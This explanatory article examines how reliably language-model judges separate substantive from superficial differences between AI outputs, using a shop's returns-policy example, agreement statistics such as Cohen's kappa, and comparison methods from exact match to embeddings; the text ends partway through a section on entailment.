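# How reliably language-model judges separate substantive from superficial differences between AI outputs

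## What the judge is asked to decide

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, often word their answers differently when asked the same question twice, and two different models almost always do. Most of these differences are harmless, but a few change what the reader will believe or do. Organisations running these models at scale cannot have a person read every pair of answers, so they increasingly have another language model review them first. Researchers use the term "judge" for a language model prompted to give a verdict on one or more AI outputs.

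The judge has to decide whether differences between outputs are substantive or superficial. A substantive difference changes the answer, claim or action under the stated criterion. A superficial difference changes only the wording, format, order or register (the level of formality). When a pair of outputs seems to differ in substance, the system escalates it, which means sending it to a person or to a more resource-intensive check. Other pairs get no further review.

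### Where the pairs come from

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, offers a mode called Model Council that sends a query to three models at once. According to CIOL, another model then reviews the three responses and writes a single answer that shows where they agree and differ.

In other cases, the outputs come from one model answering the same prompt repeatedly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. At this setting the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so in theory chance plays no part. The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and a different batch size changes the order of additions inside the model, which changes how the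 results are rounded. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so most readers would call this difference superficial, but it would be substantive to someone compiling a list of births by borough.

*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) deliberately samples five responses from one model, has a judge group them by meaning, and uses the grouping to measure the model's confidence.

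Finally, developers compare a new version of a system with the old one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of test cases whenever the model, the prompt template, the retrieval ranking or the underlying documents change significantly. The tests are meant to catch new factual errors or weakened refusals, and they don't require identical text. Ordinary software tests check that the actual output equals the expected one, and *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) explains why that check doesn't work for free text, where many different answers can be acceptable. Case-by-case comparison still matters, because a better model can be worse on particular items. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied the effect of switching to a newer model for rating search results, and found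 cases where the old model had matched the human label and the new one did not.

### One changed word

Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant answers a question about returns with "Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery", and another time with "You have 30 days from delivery to return it". These mean the same thing. A third answer, "Returns are accepted within 30 days of purchase", differs from the first by one word but changes the customer's rights. Someone who orders on 1 March and receives the parcel on 11 March can return it until 10 April under the delivery rule, but only until 31 March under the purchase rule.

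Word-overlap scores rate the harmful rewording as more similar than the harmless one. F1, a common score of this kind, doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in both texts. The two delivery answers share "30", "days" and "delivery" out of 17 words in all, which gives 35%. The first delivery answer and the purchase answer share seven words out of 16, which gives 88%. Any threshold loose enough to pass the harmless rewording also passes the harmful one. A stricter mechanical check (one that applies fixed rules without calling a model), such as exact match, would flag both pairs, and a person would have to decide which difference matters.

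The same inversion appears in research data. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which share no words and score 0% although they name the same thing in context. Embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how close they are, reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), "Mass gatherings" got an embedding score of 3.03 against the correct topic "Mass", and "Pythia" got 2.73 against "Oracle of Delphi". A judge gave those pairs 1 and 5. These were among the largest disagreements in the data, though the two methods showed the same overall trends.

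Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that no threshold on the amount of editing can separate the two kinds of difference, because a two-word change to a quantifier can alter the correct verdict while a rewritten paragraph can leave it unchanged. Whether a difference is substantive also depends on the criterion. Making a text more formal is superficial if the question is whether its claims fit the evidence, but substantive if the question is tone. The return-policy example is an easy case, and people dispute harder ones ("Deciding which differences count").

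### Four uses of a judge

In **direct comparison**, the judge sees both outputs and decides whether they differ in substance. *Latent Undertow* (2026) used this method to test whether typing errors in a prompt change a model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 594 pairs of responses, one to a clean prompt and one to a garbled version, and judged whether each pair was "substantively the same in content, depth, and refusal/compliance decision". In the return policy example, the judge should treat the two delivery answers as the same and the purchase answer as different.

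**Separate scoring** has the judge assess each output alone, and a program then counts the outputs as different if their verdicts differ. In the example, a judge that rates each answer for helpfulness without seeing the shop's policy may well give "30 days of delivery" and "30 days of purchase" the same high mark, and the program would then miss the difference.

**Reference matching** asks whether an output agrees with a known correct answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, call it answer matching. If the recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", the judge should accept "the FBI" and "F.B.I.", which a string comparison would reject. The prompt in *FactCorrector* (2026) includes worked examples of answers that don't match, such as "She bought a car yesterday" when the reference is "She bought a red car yesterday", because the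 answer omits a detail. Reference matching needs a known correct answer, which the shop has and many users of AI do not. It can also miss a difference between two wrong outputs. "30 days of purchase" and "14 days of delivery" get the same verdict because neither matches the policy, although they tell the customer different things.

In **preference judging**, the judge decides which of two outputs is better. Its choice need not depend on any difference in substance. For example, it may favour the friendlier of the two delivery sentences.

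Surveys of the field tend to leave out direct comparison, in which a judge decides whether two outputs differ in substance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists separate scoring, preference judging and scoring against a reference as the common formats. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) sorts most earlier work into judging one text, a pair or a list, and describes judging a pair as choosing the better text. Much of the published evidence on judges therefore concerns scoring or preference, and readers have to be careful when applying it to direct comparison.

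### Why results do not carry over

A judge can give two responses the same score yet detect a difference when asked to compare them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested the same GPT-5 judge on 7,000 pairs of responses. When the judge scored each response separately, the scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs. When the prompt asked which response was better and allowed a tie, the judge declared one on only 3.9%. In 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, the reference labels favoured one response. On those pairs, preference judging reached a decision 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

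Landesberg's larger test, on 5,000 prompts, shows that a judge's overall correlation with reference labels can give a misleading picture of how well it chooses between answers to the same prompt. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses, but choosing the top-scored of four answers to each prompt captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Much of the correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor, which does not help distinguish between answers to the same prompt.

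*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 pairs of responses in which one uses what the user said earlier correctly and the other contains a planted error. Across five judges, scoring the two responses separately produced ties on 35.9% of the pairs, while preference judging picked the correct response 89.0% of the time. These results suggest that preference judging works better when responses differ in substance. Because every pair did, the test could not measure how often judges mistake a superficial difference for a substantive one.

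Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small OpenAI models as judges on 29 pairs of closely matched, high-quality responses. When the judges scored the two responses separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. When asked which response was better, the same judges still chose winners, and on average 13.6% of repeated verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. A system that treated every winner as evidence of a substantive difference would escalate a lot of noise. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, similarly found that features that appeal to a judge without improving the answer flipped about 35% of preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

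*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), however, found no significant difference in how well preference judging and separate scoring agreed with reference labels. Still, the results above show that an accuracy figure for one use can't be assumed to hold for another.

Even direct comparison covers more than one question. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) showed judges two documents that were identical except for one altered sentence and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 100. When one sentence was negated in a document of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, while the older GPT-4o did so for 16%. The newer model's scores are defensible because the documents are almost the same, but they would be a poor trigger for escalation if the negated sentence were the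 one about returns. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a GPT-5.6 judge compared 60 pairs of reasoning traces (the working that a model writes out before its answer). It never used the available label "Substantially different", even for pairs to which the human annotators had unanimously given that label. The sample is small and concerns reasoning rather than answers, but it is direct evidence on the use for which there is the least evidence.

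### Counting the outcomes

Each pair has one of four outcomes, whatever the judge is used for. In the table, the positive case is a substantive difference, which is what the system is meant to find. The counts are for an invented batch of 100 pairs that a person has also labelled.

| | Outputs differ in substance | Outputs differ only superficially |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair escalated** | Correct escalation: 15 | Spurious escalation: 10 |
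| **Pair not escalated** | Missed escalation: 5 | Correct dismissal: 70 |

A missed escalation is a substantive difference that the system does not escalate, for example when it treats the purchase answer as equivalent to the delivery answer. A spurious escalation is a superficial difference that the system escalates, for example when it sends the two delivery answers to a reviewer. Reviewers notice spurious escalations because they take up reviewers' time, but nobody notices missed ones unless somebody also checks the pairs that the system did not escalate.

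The base rate is the share of compared pairs that differ in substance, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Precision is the share of escalated pairs that differ in substance, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which matters when substantive differences are rare (see "Choosing when to escalate").

The judge and the person agree on 85 of the 100 pairs. That sounds good until one considers a judge that never escalates anything, which would agree with the person on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement P_o with the agreement P_e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rates:

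κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

In the example, the person calls 20% of pairs substantive and the judge calls 25% substantive. By chance, they would both say "substantive" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of pairs and both say "superficial" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so P_e is 0.65. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. For the judge that never escalates, P_o and P_e are both 0.80, so kappa is 0. In the counterspeech study, many models also had a kappa of 0 because they gave every item the same score, which made all their pairs ties.

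A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses the conventional bands, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. It reports an average kappa of 0.801 between human experts who checked answers against a reference. The same raw agreement can give different kappas. Two human annotators in Liu and colleagues' study agreed on 83.5% of judgments, slightly less than in the invented batch, yet their kappa was 0.72. They were choosing among three labels, and chance alone would have produced much less agreement.

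Weighted kappa and correlation resemble kappa but measure different things. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale, so the judge that grouped five responses by meaning could reach a weighted kappa of 0.79 while matching the experts exactly only 66.0% of the time. A constant bias doesn't affect correlation. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of 0.45.

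Kappa also weights the two kinds of error equally. If the invented batch had ten missed escalations and five spurious ones, with the other counts unchanged, kappa would still be 0.57, even though the judge would have missed twice as many substantive differences.

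## Deciding which differences count

A judge needs its criterion in writing because a change such as a shift in tone can be substantive under one criterion and superficial under another. Standards bodies also need a written criterion when they edit technical specifications. At OASIS, a substantive change triggers a 15-day public review. Under McRae's *Definition of Substantive Change*, a change is substantive if software that complied with the old text would need modifying to comply with the new one. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, sorts changes by type instead. Its *Difference editorial technical comments* classes new units or values and added or deleted paragraphs as technical, and changes of style, grammar and punctuation as editorial. A technical change can hold up publication until someone confirms it.

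A list of types is quick to apply but sometimes wrong, since a new paragraph may only repeat an old one and a moved comma can change a rule. A test of consequences is more accurate but requires more judgment from the reader. It therefore makes sense to decide by consequences and use the list as a guide. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) used a consequence test to check reworded questions. Five annotators judged whether two versions could replace each other without changing the desired answer or behaviour. Across 1,072 pairs, they agreed with an automatic check 96.9% to 98.0% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The rewordings had already passed a filter, so most were probably easy to judge, and the figures don't show how often two people agree with each other.

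In the returns example, the shop could count a difference as substantive if it would change what a customer relying on the answer does or expects.

### A working list

| Kind of difference | One answer | Another answer | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "You have 30 days to return it" | "You have 14 days to return it" | Substantive |
| Negation | "You can return sale items" | "You cannot return sale items" | Substantive |
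| Scope | "You can return shoes" | "You can return any item" | Substantive |
| Strength of commitment | "You may get a refund" | "You will get a refund" | Substantive |
| Stated condition | "You can return it if it is unworn" | "You can return it" | Substantive |
| Omission | "Returns are free, but we keep the delivery fee" | "Returns are free" | Substantive |
| Recommended action | "Email us before you post the parcel" | "Post the parcel to our warehouse" | Substantive |
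| Format | Three facts in a paragraph | The same facts in a bulleted list | Superficial |
| Register | "You've got 30 days to send it back" | "You have 30 days in which to return the item" | Superficial |
| Order | "Returns are free and refunds take five days" | "Refunds take five days and returns are free" | Superficial |
| Paraphrase | "Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery" | "You have 30 days from delivery to return it" | Superficial |

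Differences in order or format are sometimes substantive. "Email us, then post the parcel" and "Post the parcel, then email us" differ only in order, but a customer who follows the second could lose the parcel because the warehouse can't identify it. Format matters when a program reads the output. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) told nine models to answer medical exam questions with a single letter in square brackets, and sampled ten responses per question. For one model, the program could extract an answer from at least half of the ten responses on only 91.0% of questions. One cause was missing brackets, though a doctor would read "B" and "[B]" as the same answer.

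Deletions are easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues had annotators look for scientific sentences that claim more than their evidence supports, and they warn that removing words can widen a claim. In their example, "results suggest M may reduce noise" becomes "M reduces noise", which is a stronger claim with no new words. They also warn against marking every general-sounding sentence as an overclaim, since definitions and unit conversions are general and correct.

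### Added detail, hedges and rounding

Added detail is hard to classify because it can be either helpful background or a new claim. Researchers who group answers by meaning often rely on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) treats two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that entailment in one direction is enough when one answer only adds information and both contain the relevant content. Its method uses the higher of the two entailment scores.

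The one-way rule, which accepts entailment in either direction, would match "Returns are free and refunds take five days" with "Returns are free". That is reasonable if the customer asked only about cost. However, the rule would also miss some of the substantive differences in the table, such as a wider scope ("You can return any item" entails "You can return shoes") or a dropped condition ("You can return it" entails "You can return it if it is unworn").

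Published prompts also differ on whether an answer can be less specific than the reference. The FactCorrector prompt rejects "a car" when the reference is "a red car". The prompt that Testoni and Calixto used accepts "third-generation cephalosporin", a class of antibiotics, when the reference is "ceftriaxone", one drug in that class.

Hedges are words such as "may" and "usually" that weaken a claim. Chen and colleagues planned to use added hedges as an example of a superficial edit, but dropped the idea because a hedge changes how firm a commitment is. Some hedges are only habits of style, though. In the shop's case, a hedge is substantive if the customer could hold the shop to the sentence without it but not to the sentence with it.

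Whether rounding counts as a substantive difference depends on what the reader will do with the number. "£44.60" and "about £45" are equivalent to someone deciding whether a return is worth the trouble, but not to someone checking a bank statement.

### How well people agree

Chen and colleagues had three annotators independently label 478 pairs of sentences, each made up of an original and an edited version. The annotators saw the two sentences in random order, along with the evidence, and did not know which was the original or what kind of edit had been made. They could answer that the first sentence claimed more than the evidence supported, that the second did, that neither did, or that they could not tell. Agreement in the table is the average share of sentence pairs on which two annotators gave the same answer.

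| Edit | What it does | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format shift | Adds or removes lists, bold or headings | 20 | 1.000 |
| Register shift | Makes the sentence more formal | 55 | 0.976 |
| Domain extension | Extends the claim to a neighbouring field | 25 | 0.973 |
| Reordering | Changes the order of clauses | 23 | 0.971 |
| Stronger quantifier | Turns "some" into "all" | 32 | 0.958 |
| Added intensifier | Adds a word such as "substantially" | 51 | 0.948 |
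| Removed condition | Drops the circumstances of the finding | 35 | 0.867 |
| Wider population | Covers more people or things | 42 | 0.857 |
| Tense or modality shift | Turns one observation into a standing fact | 45 | 0.852 |
| Removed hedge | Deletes a word such as "may" | 58 | 0.851 |
| Padding | Lengthens the sentence without adding content | 59 | 0.689 |
| Elaboration | Adds a clause that renames something | 33 | 0.404 |

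Overall agreement was 0.852, and only two items received three different answers. Agreement on padding and on elaboration fell below the minimum of 0.75 the researchers had set in advance, so they excluded both.

Annotators can agree closely even when an edit fails to make the intended change. For shifts of tense or modality, the majority confirmed the intended change in only 26 of 45 items, because the annotators often agreed that the claim had stayed the same. The agreement figures also include agreement by chance. Nearly every answer on register was "neither", so Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was only 0.324 for that edit despite agreement of 0.976.

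These results come from three people applying a single criterion to scientific sentences. The edits did not change numbers, reverse claims or alter recommended actions, so the study does not show how well people agree on such changes. Language-model judges noticed the substantive edits far less often than people did ("How judges respond to small changes in longer text").

### Why padding added claims

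The model that wrote the padded sentences used phrases such as "as is well known", "as is often observed" and "in practice", which add claims even though they look like filler. "As is well known" implies that a finding is widely accepted, which the evidence might not show. In 67.4% of a first batch of 46 items, the majority of annotators judged that one sentence claimed more than the evidence supported.

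Chen and colleagues revised the model's instructions three times without solving the problem. They then had a program reject any sentence containing a phrase from a fixed list, and the rate fell to 10.9% of 46 new items. This suggests using a program to check for any difference that a list of phrases can capture.

Even so, agreement between annotators didn't improve (0.601 before, 0.572 after). The remaining disagreement was about elaboration, such as changing "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator called these edits overclaims in 32 of the 46 items, while the other two almost never did. That annotator agreed well with the others on the main batch, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference. The instructions didn't cover whether a more precise name changes a claim, and both views are defensible. One reason to think it does is that a reader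 who didn't know the particles were artificial would learn it from the added phrase.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

People usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, assuming each item has one correct label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this goes wrong when a rater considers more than one verdict reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. Under forced choice, the rater must still pick one verdict. The alternative is a response set, where the rater marks every verdict they consider reasonable.

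Forced choice loses information. Suppose that raters decide whether two answers are the "same" or "different". Let *s* be the share of raters who consider only "same" reasonable, *b* the share who consider both reasonable, and *f* the probability that someone in the second group picks "same" when forced. If nobody makes mistakes, then

share answering "same" = *s* + *f* × *b*

If 70% of raters choose "same" over "different", it could be that those 70% consider only "same" reasonable and the other 30% consider only "different" reasonable, so 30% would accept "different". It could also be that 40% consider only "same" reasonable and 60% accept both, with half of that 60% picking "same", so 60% would accept "different". Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't recover raters' underlying views from forced answers unless there is an option for every combination of reasonable verdicts.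 With two verdicts, adding "maybe" is enough, provided that raters always use it when they consider both reasonable.

If people must label every pair "same" or "different", comparing judges against those labels can lead to choosing the wrong judge. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, 60 are clearly the same, 20 are clearly different and 20 could be either. The human labelers call all 20 borderline pairs "different". Judge A gets every clear pair right but calls the borderline pairs "same", so it matches the human labels on 80 pairs. Judge B calls the borderline pairs "different" but gets ten clear pairs wrong, so it matches on 90. Judge B scores higher, although it gave ten unreasonable verdicts and Judge A gave none.

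This bias is worst when people and the judge lean in opposite directions on borderline items, and forced choices alone cannot show whether they do. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of the work, covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. In simulations for the earlier version, one rating per item with a complete set of options led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings per item without a complete set.

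Items that divide people also tend to divide models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and had 13 models and three people label 100 texts from each. They measured disagreement between models as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answered "yes". This is 0 when all models agree, about 0.26 when two of the 13 dissent, and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the studies where people agreed more, it averaged 0.075 on texts that people labeled unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided them. In the studies where people agreed less, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

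The tasks involved labelling single texts, so the result may not fully apply to comparing two outputs. It still suggests that when several judges disagree about a pair, the criterion may not settle the case, and that asking one more judge to break the tie would hide this.

### Does a stricter codebook solve the problem?

Clearer labelling rules reduced disagreement between people in a test by Nakamura and colleagues, but did not eliminate it. For one of the 14 tasks, they revised the codebook (the written rules for labelling) by adding clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Most of the recent models also agreed with people more than before, but two older and weaker models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed less.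 A longer criterion may therefore help a strong judge but confuse a weak one.

The improvement is large, but it may overstate what new rules alone can do. The three people were the researchers, who had helped write the rules and had already seen the texts they relabelled. Even then, they disagreed considerably, with an agreement score of 0.64.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes of indeterminacy. A task is vague if a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined, and ambiguous if there isn't enough context to tell what someone meant. Better definitions can fix vagueness, but they can't help a judge determine whether the 30 days in "Returns are accepted within 30 days" start at purchase or delivery, because the answer doesn't include that information.

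Rules can also increase agreement while making labels less accurate. A rule that any change of wording is substantive would make every rater agree, but it would be no better than exact match. Similarly, Nakamura and colleagues note that coding every unclear text as "no" may raise agreement while making the labels less valid. They recommend keeping unclear cases separate and reporting a range. If 15 of 100 pairs clearly differ in substance and eight are unclear, the range is 15% to 23%.

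A stricter codebook is thus worth writing, but it should still allow for cases that it can't settle.

### Why "same meaning" can break down in a chain

Equivalence is transitive if, whenever A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. Exact equality is transitive, but approximate equality is not. Suppose a shop treats refund amounts as the same if they differ by no more than £5. One answer gives the refund as £44.60, a second rounds it to £45, and a third rounds the £45 to £50. The first two differ by 40p and the last two by £5, so both pairs count as the same, but the first and third differ by £5.40 and count as different.

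Small differences can add up when a system sorts several outputs into groups. Suppose a judge treats £45 as equivalent to both £44.60 and £50, but doesn't treat £44.60 and £50 as equivalent to each other. The method in *Semantic Uncertainty* compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group. If £45 comes first, all three amounts end up in one group. If £44.60 comes first, £45 joins it but £50 starts a second group. The paper acknowledges that the order of comparison can affect the groups, but reports no noticeable problem in practice. Its tests used question-answering data, and longer answers probably leave more room for small differences to add up.

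Other methods have different weaknesses. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) links every two answers that entail each other and groups all answers connected by a series of links. The order no longer matters, but if the same approach linked amounts within £5 of each other, £20 and £100 would fall in one group whenever other answers filled the range between them with no gap over £5. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) processes answers from most to least probable and compares each with the most probable member of each group. This fixes the order, but two answers could each be within £5 of that member and still be £10 apart.

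The same thing can happen without numbers. Testoni and Calixto used a prompt that groups answers recommending the same drug or drug class and separates answers recommending different drugs or classes. Ceftriaxone and ceftazidime are different drugs in the same class, so both instructions apply. Both drugs match "third-generation cephalosporin", but ceftazidime works against *Pseudomonas* bacteria and ceftriaxone generally does not. Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that more than one grouping can be valid, depending on the level of abstraction.

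A system that compares only two outputs avoids the grouping problem. A system that compares three or more can check every pair, or convert the values to a standard form and require an exact match. Rounding every amount to the nearest pound before comparing makes matching transitive, but £44.49 and £44.51 would then count as different because they round to £44 and £45.

### A criterion for the refund example

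The shop could give its judge these instructions:

> Answers A and B respond to the same customer question. Decide whether a customer who relied on A would do or expect anything different from a customer who relied on B. First, answer UNCLEAR if a careful reader could defend both DIFFERENT and SAME, for example because one answer has two reasonable readings. Do not guess which reading is more likely. Otherwise, answer DIFFERENT if A and B disagree about an amount, a date or a time limit; what the shop allows; which items or customers a rule covers; a condition or cost; how firmly the shop commits itself; or what the customer should do, including the order of steps. Amounts must match to the penny. Extra detail in one answer counts if the customer could act on it. Otherwise, answer SAME. Ignore format, tone, wording and the order of facts. Quote the words that decided your verdict.

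The UNCLEAR rule comes first because the rules would otherwise conflict. If one answer says "within 30 days" and the other says "within 30 days of delivery", the judge could treat "of delivery" as extra detail and answer DIFFERENT, although the two may well mean the same thing.

The quotation lets a person see why the judge and a rater disagreed. Chen and colleagues required their annotators to provide one. They found that a program checking the quotations must ignore differences in hyphens and quotation marks and accept more than one passage, because their early checks did neither and rejected correct labels as a result.

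| Answer A | Answer B | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery" | "You have 30 days from delivery to return it" | Same | Only the wording differs |
| "Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery" | "Returns are accepted within 30 days of purchase" | Different | The period starts at a different time |
| "Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery" | "Returns are accepted within 30 days" | Unclear | B could mean delivery or purchase |
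| "Refunds usually take five days" | "Refunds take five days" | Different | B makes a firmer promise |
| "Post it to our warehouse" | "Post it to our warehouse in Leeds" | Different | The customer could act on the location |
| "We will refund £44.60" | "We will refund about £45" | Different | The amounts do not match to the penny |

Some customers would not care about the 40p in the last row, so the penny rule will cause some unnecessary escalations. But the shop avoids chains of rounding and doesn't have to decide how large a refund error is acceptable.

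## Choosing a way to compare

The shop could apply its criterion in several ways, from comparing strings, which costs almost nothing, to making several judge calls for every pair of answers. The table lists these methods roughly from cheapest to most expensive, with an error each tends to make on the returns example.

| Method | What it takes in | How it decides | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
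| Exact match after normalisation | Two strings or fields | They are identical once a program has removed trivial differences | Escalates the two delivery answers |
| Symbolic or executable check | Two values, formulas or programs | They are equal, or give the same results on test cases | Misses delivery versus purchase if every test order arrives on the day of purchase |
| Embedding similarity | Two texts as lists of numbers | Their similarity is above a threshold | Misses delivery versus purchase because the answers share most of their words |
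| Two-way entailment | The question and two texts | Each text follows from the other | Escalates "30 days from delivery" against a full sentence with the same meaning |
| Direct question to a judge | The question, two outputs and the criterion | The judge gives a verdict | Overlooks one changed word in a long answer |
| Claim-by-claim comparison | Two outputs split into single claims | Each claim has a match in the other output | Misses a change in the order of steps |

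### Exact match after normalisation

Normalisation removes differences that should not matter for a given type of value. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) sets a rule for each type. For short text, a program ignores capitals, punctuation and articles such as "the". For numbers, it strips units and thousands separators and allows a relative difference of one in a million. For dates, it reads several formats and lets a missing month or day match anything.

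These rules can also remove differences that matter. "30 days" and "30 weeks" both become 30 when their units are removed. The date rule matches "2000" with both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000.

Exact match works much better on a single field than on whole sentences. If the shop's assistant also recorded each answer as a number of days and a starting event, both delivery answers would give "30, delivery" and the purchase answer would give "30, purchase". Exact match would then get all three comparisons right.

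Chejarla tested single-field comparison without a judge, on 6,000 questions with eight models. He compared each model's answer at temperature 0 with two others, one from the same model under a different prompt and one from a model of another family. All three answers matched on 70.1% of items, and 5.4% of those answers were wrong, compared with 23.6% overall. Escalating the remaining items would have sent 84% of all errors to a reviewer.

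The second answer was much less likely to repeat a mistake in the first when it came from a model in another family. A fresh sample from the same model at temperature 0.8 repeated the mistake 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the task, while the model from another family repeated it 19% to 44% of the time. Comparing answers cannot catch a mistake that all the models share ("Differences that comparing outputs does not reveal").

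### Symbolic checks and test suites

A symbolic check tests whether two expressions have the same value, so it should accept 0.028672 when the reference is 448/15625. Simpler rule-based checkers often fail at this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes one that rejected this answer because it was not written as a fraction. Across 500 maths answers, the checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none. *TinyV* (2025) lists rejections caused by even smaller differences, such as "f(x) = 2 x" against "f(x)=2x", and an interval that ends in "+∞" against one that ends in "∞".

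*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found the same pattern when it tested three rule-based maths checkers on four datasets. At least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected between 5% and 22% of correct answers. The problem is worse outside pure maths. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of them. Some of Gemini's verdicts were probably wrong, but those errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

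Results also depend on the checker's configuration. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. One configuration also accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. If the shop stored refunds in pence, that checker would treat £100.00 and £100.01 as equal, which breaks the penny rule.

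An executable check runs two programs on the same test cases and treats them as equivalent if the results match. It usually errs by accepting an incorrect program, because the tests cover only some of the possible situations. Gupta and Joshi report that writing 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered models' measured success rates by up to 28.9%. An attacker allowed repeated attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, found a patch known to be incorrect that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

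The shop could test its two return rules by computing the last day for a return under each. The rules give different dates for the earlier example, an order placed on 1 March that arrives on 11 March. For an order that the customer collects on 1 March, both give 31 March, so a test suite of only collected orders would not detect the difference.

### Embedding similarity

Programs usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A system then treats any pair above a threshold as equivalent. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a system that used this method to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The system was supposed to raise an alarm when similarity fell below 0.60.

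The system caught none of 56 changes in meaning, all of which scored at least 0.832. In one, an instruction to "withhold the study drug" from patients with chest tightness became an instruction to "administer" it, and the pair scored 0.96. A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, well within the range of scores for the changed instructions. The system did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changes of quantity, both of which the shop's criterion counts as substantive.

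This happens partly because a reversal often changes fewer words than a faithful rewording, as in the returns example. Frias therefore built a second set of pairs in which reversals and faithful rewordings shared about the same number of words with the original. On these pairs, the two best of nine embedding set-ups separated reversals from faithful rewordings with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful rewording scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

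Embeddings therefore carry information about meaning, but the best threshold depended on how many words the two texts shared, which a single fixed threshold ignores. The test sets had only ten pairs of each kind per task, and the 56 changes came from an audit of one system. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports a larger test consistent with this. Changing only the key fact in 1,000 correct answers produced versions with an average similarity of 0.91 to the originals.

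### Two-way entailment and semantic entropy

Two-way entailment treats texts as equivalent only if each follows from the other. A parcel cannot arrive before the customer orders it, so a shop that accepts returns within 30 days of delivery also accepts them within 30 days of purchase. The delivery answer therefore entails the purchase answer, but not the reverse. A one-way test could merge the two answers, while a two-way test keeps them apart if the model reasons correctly.

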